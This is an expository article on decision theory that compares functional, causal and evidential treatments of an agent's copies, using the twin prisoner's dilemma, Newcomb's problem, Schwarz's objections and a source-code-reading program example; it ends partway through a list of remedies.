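# Functional and low-level correlation between copies of an agent in decision theory

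## The problem of deciding alongside a copy of yourself

Functional correlation and low-level correlation are two kinds of link between an agent's choices and those of its copy. An agent is anything, such as a person or a computer program, that chooses between options based on what it believes and wants. A copy is a second physical system built like the agent. Functional correlation holds when the two systems give the same outputs because they compute the same function from inputs to outputs. Low-level correlation holds when facts about one system's internal workings (its code, intermediate steps or hardware) are evidence about the other's. Copies normally have both. Decision theorists disagree about which kind an agent should use in its reasoning when its payoff depends on what the copy does, and about whether low-level correlation can matter at all once the function is fixed.

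### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The usual starting point is a prisoner's dilemma in which the other prisoner is a psychological twin. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her twin who must each cooperate or defect, in separate rooms and without communicating. Both know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations. The payoffs are given in dollars, which stand for how much each outcome is worth to them.

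| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

In either column the agent is $1,000 better off if she defects. Nothing she does in her room affects what happens in her twin's, so she may conclude that she should defect. Her twin reasons the same way, and each of them leaves with $1,000.

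But she could also reason that a twin who thinks exactly as she does will make the same choice she makes. The two cells in which they act differently then cannot occur, and she is choosing between $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects, so she should cooperate.

Both calculations are correct. The arguments differ in what the agent may hold fixed when she compares her options: the first holds the twin's act fixed, and the second lets it vary with hers. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that it is rational to defect no matter how alike the partners are or how certain they are that they will decide alike.

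### Levels at which a copy can match

"Thinks exactly as she does" can mean several things. Lewis wrote that a replica of a person might be an atom-for-atom duplicate in flesh and blood, a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus, or marks on paper. The abacus resembles the person only through a complicated correspondence between its parts and hers, but Lewis thought it could still serve as a replica if it matched her in the respects relevant to the decision. Which respects are relevant depends on the level at which one describes the two systems.

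The most detailed description of an agent specifies its physical state. Leslie (1991) imagined a double of himself in the other half of the universe, so exact that if Leslie threw a stone, the double would have to throw one too. He called this "quasi-causing" the other throw. No signal passes between the two halves, but he thought quasi-causation was just as good as causation for guaranteeing that things get done.

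The code and the intermediate steps, meaning the procedure the system follows to reach its answer, are one level above the physical state. The decision function is the next level up, and it specifies what the system outputs for each input but not how. Computer scientists have tried to define the boundaries between these levels. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, distinguished programs, algorithms and functions, each less detailed than the last. Mergesort and quicksort are different algorithms for the same function, sorting a list, and mergesort can itself be written as many different programs.

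The middle of this range has no clear boundaries. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has a version that uses division and a version that uses repeated subtraction. Given 6 and 45, the first reduces 45 to the remainder 3 in one step, while the second takes seven subtractions. Both then output 3. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, think it debatable whether these are one algorithm or two. They add that on a very simple computer that writes numbers as strings of tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. They conclude that no precise relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". A later paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), rejects as far too coarse the rule that two programs are the same whenever they compute the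 same function. That rule would equate a fast method for finding the cheapest network that links a set of points with a brute-force search through every possible network.

The remaining level is the single act, such as this agent cooperating in this room. An act is one output on one occasion, whereas a function also determines what the agent would have done in situations that never came up. Suppose one program cooperates with everybody and another cooperates only with partners that reason as it does. The programs compute different functions, but their acts match when the partner reasons like the second program, because both cooperate. With any other partner, only the first cooperates.

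Systems that match in detail usually also match under broader descriptions. Two deterministic systems in the same physical state, with the same inputs, go through the same steps and produce the same act. The reverse doesn't hold, since different functions can produce the same act and different procedures can compute the same function. Two copies of one program can also act differently if they receive different inputs or draw on different sources of randomness.

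Yudkowsky and Soares use a pair of calculators to show that machines built differently can compute the same function. The calculators are on opposite sides of the globe and may differ in design, but if both work, both will display 7336 when given 6288 + 1048. Imagine that one adds column by column from the right. It gets 16 in the units column, writes 6 and carries 1, then gets 13 in the tens column, writes 3 and carries 1, and continues leftward. The other adds 1000 first, which makes 7288, and then adds 48. The first machine never produces the number 7288, and the second doesn't carry from units to tens until its last step. Anyone who reads the answer off one can still be confident about the other without relying on any similarity in their machinery, though not certain, since a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit.

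Calculators of the same model would share more than this. If a design fault made both drop every carry, both would display 7226. Their shared machinery seems to explain this matching error, while the fact that both are built to add does not. One can reply that the two faulty machines still compute the same function, a defective version of addition, and that once we identify this function correctly, the wiring explains nothing more. Much of the dispute over copies is about whether that reply always works.

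### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Decision theorists test their theories on two older cases. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The contents can no longer change, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever it holds. Yet most people who take only the opaque box leave with $1,000,000, while most who take both leave with $1,000.

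Lewis argued that the twin prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. He observed that the best way to predict someone is to build a replica of her, put it in a replica of her situation, and watch what it does. The twin in the other room is already such a replica. The agent's problem is the same whether or not anybody uses the twin to form a prediction, because her million depends on what the twin does either way. This view is widely but not universally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites Hurley and Bermúdez for arguments that the two puzzles differ significantly.

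The puzzle arises even when the replica is a fairly poor one. Lewis worked out how reliable a guide the other prisoner must be to one's own choice before the two lines of reasoning conflict. With a thousand dollars set against a million, any reliability above 50.05% is enough. This matters for the question of levels because, in practice, an agent is far more likely to meet a near-copy than a perfect duplicate.

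The smoking lesion has much the same structure, but most people's intuitions about it go the other way. In this hypothetical, smoking and fatal lung cancer are correlated only because an arterial lesion causes both. The lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of those who have it get cancer, compared with 1% of those who don't. Smoking itself does no harm. The agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Abstaining looks like a way of hiding from bad news, because it can't change whether she has the lesion.

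In both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem, the outcome depends on something the agent cannot causally affect, and her act is evidence about it. A theory that recommends taking one box because one-boxers get rich must therefore explain why it doesn't also recommend abstaining from smoking because abstainers live longer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two cases differ in the source of the correlation, since the predictor has a model of how the agent decides and the lesion does not.

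They admit, however, that the smoking case is not a clean test, calling it "badly confused" and keeping it only for its historical significance. An agent who doesn't know whether she has the lesion must also not know how much she likes smoking, which is odd for someone deciding whether to smoke. Also, if everyone in the population followed a theory that forbids smoking, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that was supposed to worry them would not exist. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) drop the case, partly for the first reason, and use a blackmail problem instead.

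### One formula, several hypotheticals

The rival theories share more than their verdicts suggest. All of them tell the agent to maximise expected utility, which is an average of how good the possible outcomes of an act are, weighted by how probable they are if she performs it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here *a* is an act, *x* is what the agent has observed so far, the *oⱼ* are the possible outcomes, and *U* measures how much she values each outcome. The hooked arrow stands for "if". The term P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) is the probability of outcome *oⱼ* in the hypothetical for *a*, which is the agent's picture of what the world would be like if she did *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. The agent makes them from her beliefs to compare her options, then discards them.

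An agent choosing between acts has to consider how probable each outcome would be if it took each act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to use the same probability of passing in both hypotheticals, when studying would raise it. Everyone agrees that this is a mistake, but when a copy of the agent is in the next room, it is much less obvious which probabilities should change with the act.

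Yudkowsky and Soares say the theories differ in how the agent represents the world and in how she builds hypotheticals from that representation. The representation is there to support the hypotheticals. For instance, an agent needs a map of causes only if her hypotheticals are supposed to follow cause and effect. So the main difference is in how to build the hypotheticals, and its effect is easy to calculate in the twin dilemma. Let *q* be the probability, given either act, that the twin does the same as the agent, and let *p* be the probability that the twin cooperates.

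| Theory | What the hypothetical changes | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | The act, and everything it is evidence for | $1,000,000 × *q* | $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *q* |
| Causal | The act, and what it causes | $1,000,000 × *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 |
| Functional | The output of the function both twins compute | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Under the causal calculation, defecting has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than cooperating, whatever the value of *p*. Under the evidential calculation, cooperating has the higher expected payoff once *q* exceeds 0.5005, which is again Lewis's threshold. The functional calculation in the table assumes a perfect twin and relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, the relation two systems have to a function they both compute.

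For a perfect twin, the evidential and functional calculations give exactly the same dollar values, so the case cannot show which kind of correlation the result depends on. We need copies whose functional and low-level correlations differ, such as a system of a different build that computes the same function, one with the same code and a different input, or a near-copy. The theories are also least developed for these cases. Soares and Levinstein describe the twin as running "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and they concede that a full statement of functional decision theory would require a notion of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work.

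*Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, an essay from an online research forum, considers two instances of one agent that run from the same source code. Calling either instance an "agent" keeps its input-output behaviour and discards the loops, function calls and arithmetic underneath. The essay proposes that describing a single instance as a separate agent is not a valid abstraction (a summary that leaves the details of separate parts independent of one another), because both instances share those low-level details. It also raises the obvious objection that the outcome depends only on what the two instances do, so an agent that cares about the outcome seems to have no reason to care about shared machinery. The payoff table for the twins supports this objection, since it has entries for cooperating and defecting but none for how either twin reached its choice.

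An agent with a copy has to decide which level to vary when she imagines acting differently: her own act, the function that she and the copy compute, or the machinery that computes it. If she should vary the function, she also has to decide whether anything below that level still matters.

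## Functional decision theory: choosing for every instance of the function

According to functional decision theory, an agent should evaluate her options by varying the output of her decision function. To consider what would happen if she cooperated, she supposes that the function returns "cooperate" and works out what would be different wherever something computes it, including in a copy of her in the next room. The argument for this starts from the two calculators.

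### The calculator argument

Even when the two calculators differ in design, shared history might explain their agreement about 6288 + 1048, since any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same events. To remove this explanation, Yudkowsky and Soares place the calculators on different sides of the universe. If both worked and did the same sum, one would suspect that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. No inventor or factory connects these machines, but anyone who reads 7336 off one can still predict what the other will display.

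Suppose that a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are computing the same sum, and that both happen to be pink. If the owner of the Paris calculator had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But if the sum had a different answer, both displays would be different, as long as both machines worked.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this contrast to explain subjunctive dependence. Both machines subjunctively depend on the function they compute, not on each other. Yudkowsky and Soares say they put it this way only for ease of exposition and take no view on whether functions exist as abstract objects. They count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator had displayed something else, a scribe copying down its display would have written something else, so her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively.

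The pink calculators are an easy case because their colors match by coincidence. Two calculators from one production line might instead both be pink because the factory bought pink plastic, and both would have been green if it had bought green plastic. Their match would then have a common cause, but one unrelated to the sum. The example therefore shows that coincidence is not enough for subjunctive dependence, but it does not settle what an agent should do about correlations that come from shared machinery.

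### Earlier versions, and the missing common cause

Yudkowsky and Soares list Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) among the forerunners of functional decision theory, and they take from him a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in one box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in the other. An agent who sees the million is seeing the result of a prediction about the function she is now computing. Under functional decision theory, she should leave the $1,000, even though she can see the million.

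Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which founded what is now called updateless decision theory, treats the agent as a program, S. Dai argues that if another program, S′, always gives the same output as S for the same input, then choosing an output for S must also affect what happens wherever S′ runs. The relation can be partial, since S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs. Dai simply assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to work out such consequences, and he calls the general problem open.

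Eliezer Yudkowsky called his own version timeless decision theory. His one-sentence summary, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". He also argued there that common physical causes alone can't explain why two calculators agree.

The argument uses a rule for reading causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. If two events are correlated only because they share causes, the causes screen off one event from the other. Suppose two envelopes containing matching cards leave Earth, one for Mars and one for Venus. If we open the Mars envelope, we learn what is in the Venus envelope. But if we had already seen which cards went into the envelopes, we would learn nothing new about the Venus envelope by opening the Mars one.

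If we replace the envelopes with calculators, both set to multiply 123 by 456, their displays are correlated even when we know the exact physical state in which each calculator starts. Someone who hasn't done the multiplication and learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088 will conclude that the Venus calculator does too. But the rule implies that the displays should be independent, because we know all their physical causes. Yudkowsky infers that the graph is missing a common factor, the result of the computation. We are uncertain about this result even though it follows from what we already know, which makes this a case of logical uncertainty.

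The missing factor also behaves like a cause when the machines are unreliable. If three calculators with slightly erratic transistors show 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, we treat the displays as evidence about a correct answer that lies behind all three, and conclude that it is probably 56,088. (This assumes that the errors are independent, unlike those that come from a shared design fault.)

A commenter on Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) defends the extra factor but concedes that logical uncertainty disappears with enough analysis. Someone who has already multiplied 123 by 456 knows what both calculators will show, so she has no remaining correlation to explain. The argument therefore supports a claim about how a reasoner with limited computing power should represent the world. An agent who is still deciding is in that position with respect to her own function,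 because she hasn't yet worked out what it returns. But the calculator example alone doesn't justify the further claim that she should choose as though she were setting the function's value.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, developed the theory as an extension of causal graphs. He presented it as a formal version of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, that players who reason alike can both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

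### Intervening on the function

Yudkowsky and Soares state the theory as a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, *x* is what she has observed, and *V* is how much she values the outcome. *G* is a graph of what depends on what, logically as well as causally. The formula picks the act *a* that gives *V* the highest expected value. FDT(P, G, x) on the left is the act the agent chooses, while on the right it is a variable in her model that stands for the output she hasn't worked out yet. The *do* operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a given value, recalculates whatever is downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged.

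A causal agent can use almost the same formula, but she intervenes on a variable for her physical act. Soares and Levinstein's slogan for the functional approach is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difference using the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. A word printed on ten pages is one type with ten tokens. Similarly, the agent's cooperating in this room and her twin's cooperating in the other room are two tokens of one type, which is this function's returning "cooperate" on this input. A causal agent intervenes on the token, while a functional agent intervenes on the type.

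In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent observes nothing before she chooses, so *x* drops out. Her graph has arrows from FDT(P, G) to her act and her twin's act, and from both acts to the payoff. To evaluate cooperating, she sets FDT(P, G) to "cooperate". Both acts are downstream, so both become "cooperate", and the payoff is $1,000,000. Setting it to "defect" changes both acts to "defect", and the payoff is $1,000. The formula therefore returns "cooperate". She never considers a case in which the twins act differently, because no value of the variable produces one.

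The variable's name includes the agent's observations. A copy that has observed *y* instead of *x* computes a different variable, so supposing an output for *x* changes the copy's act only if the graph connects the two variables. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of the theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy, but they set it aside for simplicity. They concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory method for inferring such a graph from observation and experiment, as Pearl does for causal graphs.

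The idea that an agent could control a mathematical function may sound absurd, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theory has the same difficulty. A deterministic agent can physically take only one action, yet causal theorists tell her to imagine taking each of the others. They argue that if this is legitimate, she may also imagine different outputs of a function that has only one. The parallel isn't exact, because a different act is at worst inconsistent with the laws of nature and the past, while a different output for the same function and input is inconsistent with logic. Philosophers have a much better idea of how to reason about the first kind of inconsistency.

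### What the hypothetical keeps and discards

When a functional agent imagines acting differently, she imagines changes to all and only the things that subjunctively depend on her function's output. These include her twin's act, a prediction by someone who has modelled her, and anything that follows from these. She holds the hardware fixed, even if both twins run on the same kind of chip.

Facts about hardware still matter before she compares options. If the machine in the next room has the same chip and the same code, that is excellent evidence that it computes the same function, and she needs such evidence to draw the graph. Once she has drawn it, she treats the chip as fixed when she compares her options.

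Soares and Levinstein give an example in which functional decision theory ignores a strong correlation between an agent's choice and the prediction. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. The predictor is as accurate about blue-eyed people as in the ordinary version. But if a blue-eyed agent's function returned "take one box", the agent's eyes would still be blue and the prediction would be the same, so functional decision theory tells the agent to take both.

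The theory treats the smoking lesion in the same way. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains this for the earlier theory, timeless decision theory, which does not revise beliefs about anything upstream of the function's output. If the agent notices that she wants to smoke, she has already learned all she can about the lesion from that desire, and choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence about it.

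Murder Lesion, a case the philosopher James Joyce discussed in 2012, is harder. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss, which makes life in the country worse (a value of −30). Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit (+10). Not shooting is worth 0. At these rates, two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, and their shots are worth about −16.7 on average. If the agent instead uses the 20% chance that a random person has the lesion, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = +2.

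Soares and Levinstein argue that a lesion can't change what a fixed function returns for fixed inputs, so it must affect the act some other way. In their model, it makes the agent more likely to have a hard-wired tendency to shoot, which sometimes overrides the function's output. When the output does affect the act, the chance of a lesion is still 20%, and the function returns "shoot". They admit that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, and that the correct answer can change if the story is filled in differently. So an agent following the theory can ignore the lesion only after someone has decided that the lesion acts from outside the function.

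### Imperfect copies

If a copy sometimes makes mistakes, or a predictor's model is slightly wrong, the correlation between the two outputs weakens but does not disappear. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares add a separate variable for whether the prediction is accurate. The prediction has a 99% chance of being accurate whatever the function returns, so taking one box is worth $990,000 in expectation and taking both is worth $11,000.

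The same method gives the weakest link between agent and twin that still justifies cooperation in the twin dilemma. Let *s* be the probability that the agent's function determines the twin's act. If something else determines it, the twin cooperates with probability *c* regardless of what the function returns.

- Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*).
- Defecting is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − *s*) × *c* + $1,000.

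The difference is $1,000,000 × *s* − $1,000, so a functional agent cooperates whenever *s* is above 0.001, whatever the value of *c*. If *c* is one half, an *s* of 0.001 means that the twins act alike 50.05% of the time, which is Lewis's threshold. But if the twins act alike 90% of the time only because a shared temperament overrides the function in both of them, *s* is zero and a functional agent defects.

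This calculation works for a copy that computes the function and occasionally fails. It doesn't obviously work for a near-copy that reliably computes a slightly different function, because it never computes the agent's function. Soares and Levinstein say that the two outputs should still vary together, but to support this they would need a theory of similarity, which they leave to future work.

Soares and Levinstein also extend the theory to predictors that contain no copy of the agent. Suppose Death has an appointment book listing where each person will be tomorrow. He doesn't know how the agent thinks and only looks up her name. They hold that if she believes the book is reliable, then in her view its entry for her depends on what her function returns. This goes beyond the definition based on two systems that compute the same function, because a book doesn't compute anything. Reliability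 alone can't explain the dependence, because the predictor who looked at eye colour was also reliable about blue-eyed people. The agent has to judge why a prediction is accurate, and Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that the theory needs a more general account of when a prediction depends on her algorithm.

### The argument from results

The main argument that defenders of the theory give for choosing for all instances of one's function is that agents who do so fare well. Soares and Levinstein use a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death has told an agent that he is coming for her tomorrow, and she will survive only if they are in different cities. Survival is worth $1,000 to her. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, and Death has predicted perfectly which she will do, perhaps by running a copy of her decision procedure. She can also pay $1 for a truly random coin to decide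 for her, which gives her a 50% chance of survival.

A functional agent imagines Death's location changing with her choice of city. Staying and leaving are each worth $0 and the coin is worth $499, so she buys it. A causal agent treats Death's location as fixed. Whatever probabilities she assigns, at least one city seems to offer at least an even chance of survival, worth $500 or more. She therefore refuses the coin and dies, on the versions of causal theory that Soares and Levinstein consider.

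Yudkowsky and Soares claim more broadly that they know of no intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival. Copies make it hard to say what "fair" means. Suppose someone has a copy of a functional agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The functional agent is always punished, while agents who follow other theories may not be. Yudkowsky and Soares think a causal agent's results should be compared with the functional agent's only when the causal agent faces a copy of himself, but they have no general rule for converting one problem into the other.

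### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version of the twin dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares about the other. Schwarz thinks Twinky should confess and calls the advice to stay silent "insane", though he accepts that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

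He grants that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he would rather compare how agents do in a given decision problem, however they got into it. Confessing shortens Twinky's sentence by one year if the clone is silent and by five if the clone confesses. A functional theorist will answer that this comparison includes cases where the clones act differently, and those never happen. So the disagreement about how to measure success is the original disagreement about what to hold fixed, and neither side can settle it by comparing results.

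Schwarz also proposes getting clones to cooperate by changing what they care about. If Twinky minds her clone's sentence as much as her own, she wants to minimise the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky is also silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten whatever Twinky does. Silence is never worse, so a causal agent can choose it. This is a good way to design agents that cooperate with their copies, but it doesn't tell a selfish agent what to do. A commenter on the post also objected that the proposal blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy.

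Another dispute is about what a causal agent imagines when she considers an act. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same, which is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Schwarz disagrees. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function returns "one box" as well. This seems right, and it means that causal hypotheticals needn't be impossible. But it creates a problem in the twin dilemma. If the agent's function returns "cooperate" in the hypothetical and her clone still defects, they no longer compute the same function, so the agent has set aside something she knows about her situation.

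Schwarz wonders why a functional agent couldn't similarly suppose only that she is the kind of agent who cooperates, which would avoid supposing a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different function. But her twin and her predictors still respond to the original one. To keep their behaviour in line with hers, she must imagine that everything that computes or predicts the original function acts as if that function had returned something else, which again means supposing a mathematical falsehood.

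Schwarz's own example, Procreation, is about how far the set of copies extends. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Schwarz argues that the theory therefore recommends having children, and that the man ends up worse off than a causal agent would.

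One reader replied that the story is inconsistent, because the father would have had the same reason to have children only if his own existence had depended on his father's choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. Another reader argued that the comparison is uneven, since the functional agent's alternative to a miserable life is never existing, while the causal agent's is a good life. The example is most damaging if father and son computed the same function on the same input. If their situations differed in ways that mattered to the decision, the theory needn't treat the father as a copy, but it then needs a rule for when two agents count as running the same function.

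The discussion under the post also produced a case that is awkward for Schwarz. A reader described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that control it by majority vote, and Schwarz adapted this to three human pilots who reason from the same data. Suppose they should divert to the nearest airport if one of them has malfunctioned, and otherwise fly on. A single vote matters only when the other two disagree, which suggests a malfunction, so each pilot seems to have a causal reason to vote for diverting. All three therefore vote to divert, and the plane diverts on every flight. Schwarz's intuition was that the pilots should vote to fly on. He called the case perplexing at first glance and noted that it would be relatively easy to set up.

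A functional pilot supposes that all three votes change together, and votes to fly on. The reader who proposed the autopilots doubted that this would work in practice. The same function has already issued many commands during the flight, so supposing that it now returns something else might imply that it also did so earlier, which would contradict the instruments. One can reply that the earlier commands were outputs for different instrument readings, and that the formula varies only the output for the current ones. But Schwarz had already asked in his referee report whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem may hold the function's outputs for other problems fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares give no general answer.

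## Evidential decision theory: any correlation counts if it is evidence

Evidential decision theory doesn't require an answer to the question of when two agents run the same function. An evidential agent considers what she should expect if she learns that she has performed a given act, and chooses the act that would be the best news. If her cooperating is evidence that her copy cooperates, she has a reason to cooperate, whether the correlation comes from a shared function, shared code, a shared upbringing or something nobody has identified.

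### The formula

All the theories use the same expected utility formula, with a hooked arrow for "if". The evidential agent replaces the arrow with an ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | x, a) · U(oⱼ)

P(oⱼ | x, a) is the probability of outcome *oⱼ* given that she has observed *x* and does *a*. To find it, she discards every possibility in which she doesn't do *a* and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. She doesn't need a graph of what depends on what. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts this as an advantage, because probabilistic dependence has an exact definition, whereas many philosophers have found causation obscure. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether.

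The formula also includes no preferred level of description. Facts about code, hardware or upbringing belong to *x*, and they matter if they change how strong the agent's act is as evidence about her copy's act. In the earlier example, two calculators of the same model both drop every carry. Someone who knows that they share a design, and sees one display 7226, should expect 7226 on the other. She needn't decide whether the machines compute a defective version of addition or compute ordinary addition badly, because her expectation is the same either way.

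### How strong the evidence must be

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let *q* now be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and *r* the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent defects.

- Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × *q*.
- Defecting is worth $1,001,000 × *r* + $1,000 × (1 − *r*), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × *r* + $1,000.

The difference is $1,000,000 × (*q* − *r*) − $1,000, so cooperating is better whenever *q* − *r* exceeds 0.001. Lewis expressed this threshold as an average reliability of 50.05%. He averaged the probability of a match if she cooperates, *q*, and the probability of a match if she defects, 1 − *r*.

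Only the gap between *q* and *r* matters, not how likely the twin is to cooperate overall:

| *q* | *r* | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | $20,000 | $11,000 |

In the last row, the evidential agent cooperates even though the twin will almost certainly defect. In the middle row, the twin will probably cooperate, but the agent defects because her act is no evidence of what the twin will do.

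An evidential agent who knows only that the twins match 90% of the time is in the first row, and she cooperates. Unlike a functional agent, she doesn't ask whether the match comes from a shared function or from a shared temperament that overrides it.

The required gap depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people who think alike each send in a C or a D. Each C gives every other player $2, and each D gives its sender $5. If everyone sends C, each gets $38, and if everyone sends D, each gets $5. Cooperating pays only if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5, so each of the 19 others must be about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if the agent does.

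Oesterheld thinks this correlation weakens gradually as players become less alike. A near-copy may have forgotten a childhood memory, be better at basketball, or have received the letter in a different typeface. Such differences hardly affect how anyone reasons about the game, so the players will very likely still make the same choice.

He is interested in much weaker correlations too, because he wants to know whether people should cooperate with agents in distant parts of a vast universe. If an agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, she can expect 10 million more cooperators. The total can be large even if her decision correlates with those of only a tiny fraction of all agents.

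### Alice, Bob and similar source code

One example in the literature on this kind of long-distance cooperation is a prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs, Alice and Bob, that can read each other's source code. The programs are about equally complex, so neither can work out what the other will do just by running it. Alice notices that Bob's code defects whenever an error interrupts it. This makes her slightly more confident that Bob will defect, but she doesn't know how often errors occur.

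She then notices that the two programs have a similar overall structure, have loops nested to the same depth, or came from the same training method. She can't work out either program's output from this, but it makes her more confident that the outputs will match. If she ends up with *q* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.5, cooperating is worth $600,000 to her and defecting is worth $501,000.

Alice has no proof that the programs compute the same function, and they may well not. Her evidence about their low-level structure is enough for an evidential agent to cooperate, but only because she is uncertain what Bob's program will do. If she could calculate that it cooperates, *q* and *r* would both be 1, and she would defect.

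Oesterheld points out that correlations between decisions make sense only if probabilities are degrees of belief, not measurable frequencies. If two similar agents made the same choice every time, an observer would find no correlation between their choices, because neither agent's choice ever varied.

### Are such correlations subjective?

A sceptical argument begins from the fact that Alice's program has only one output, which follows from its code. Suppose that output is "cooperate". Her estimate of what Bob does if she cooperates can then be tested against what he does, but her estimate of what he does if she defects can't be, because it is mathematically false that she defects. It is like asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of π were 9. The consequences of different laws of physics can at least be calculated from those laws, but here the mathematics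 needed for the calculation is itself supposed to be different.

Two agents could therefore agree about every mathematical fact they can check and still disagree about these conditionals. The correlations are subjective in the sense that getting the facts right does little to make agents agree about conditionals whose antecedents never come true. This is a stronger claim than that beliefs depend on experience, but it doesn't imply that mathematics varies from one reasoner to another.

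This can prevent cooperation that both agents want. Suppose Alice is considering a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. From patterns she has seen in other programs, she concludes that his program would respond badly, so she doesn't commit. Bob has learned different patterns and concludes that he would have reciprocated. They don't cooperate, and because Alice never made the commitment, neither discovers a mistake, so they could repeat this indefinitely.

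Talking may not help. If Alice announces "If you say coconut, I will cooperate", Bob learns that her program produces that sentence. Whether it would cooperate if he said "coconut" is a separate question, and he may judge it differently than she does.

Several remedies are available, none of them certain to work:

- Each agent can occasionally act at random. This tests conditionals that would otherwise go untested, but it costs something each time and can upset cooperation that was already working.
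- The agents can agree to follow the result of some third computation that neither has run yet. They then create a correlation instead of estimating one, although each still has to judge whether the other will really follow the result.
- If the disagreement is about one number, they can average their estimates. Suppose two allies are considering a joint act, and one thinks a distant agent is 90% likely to reciprocate if they act and 30% likely if they don't, while the other sees almost no link. An average gives them a figure to use, but neither has learned whose reasoning was better.

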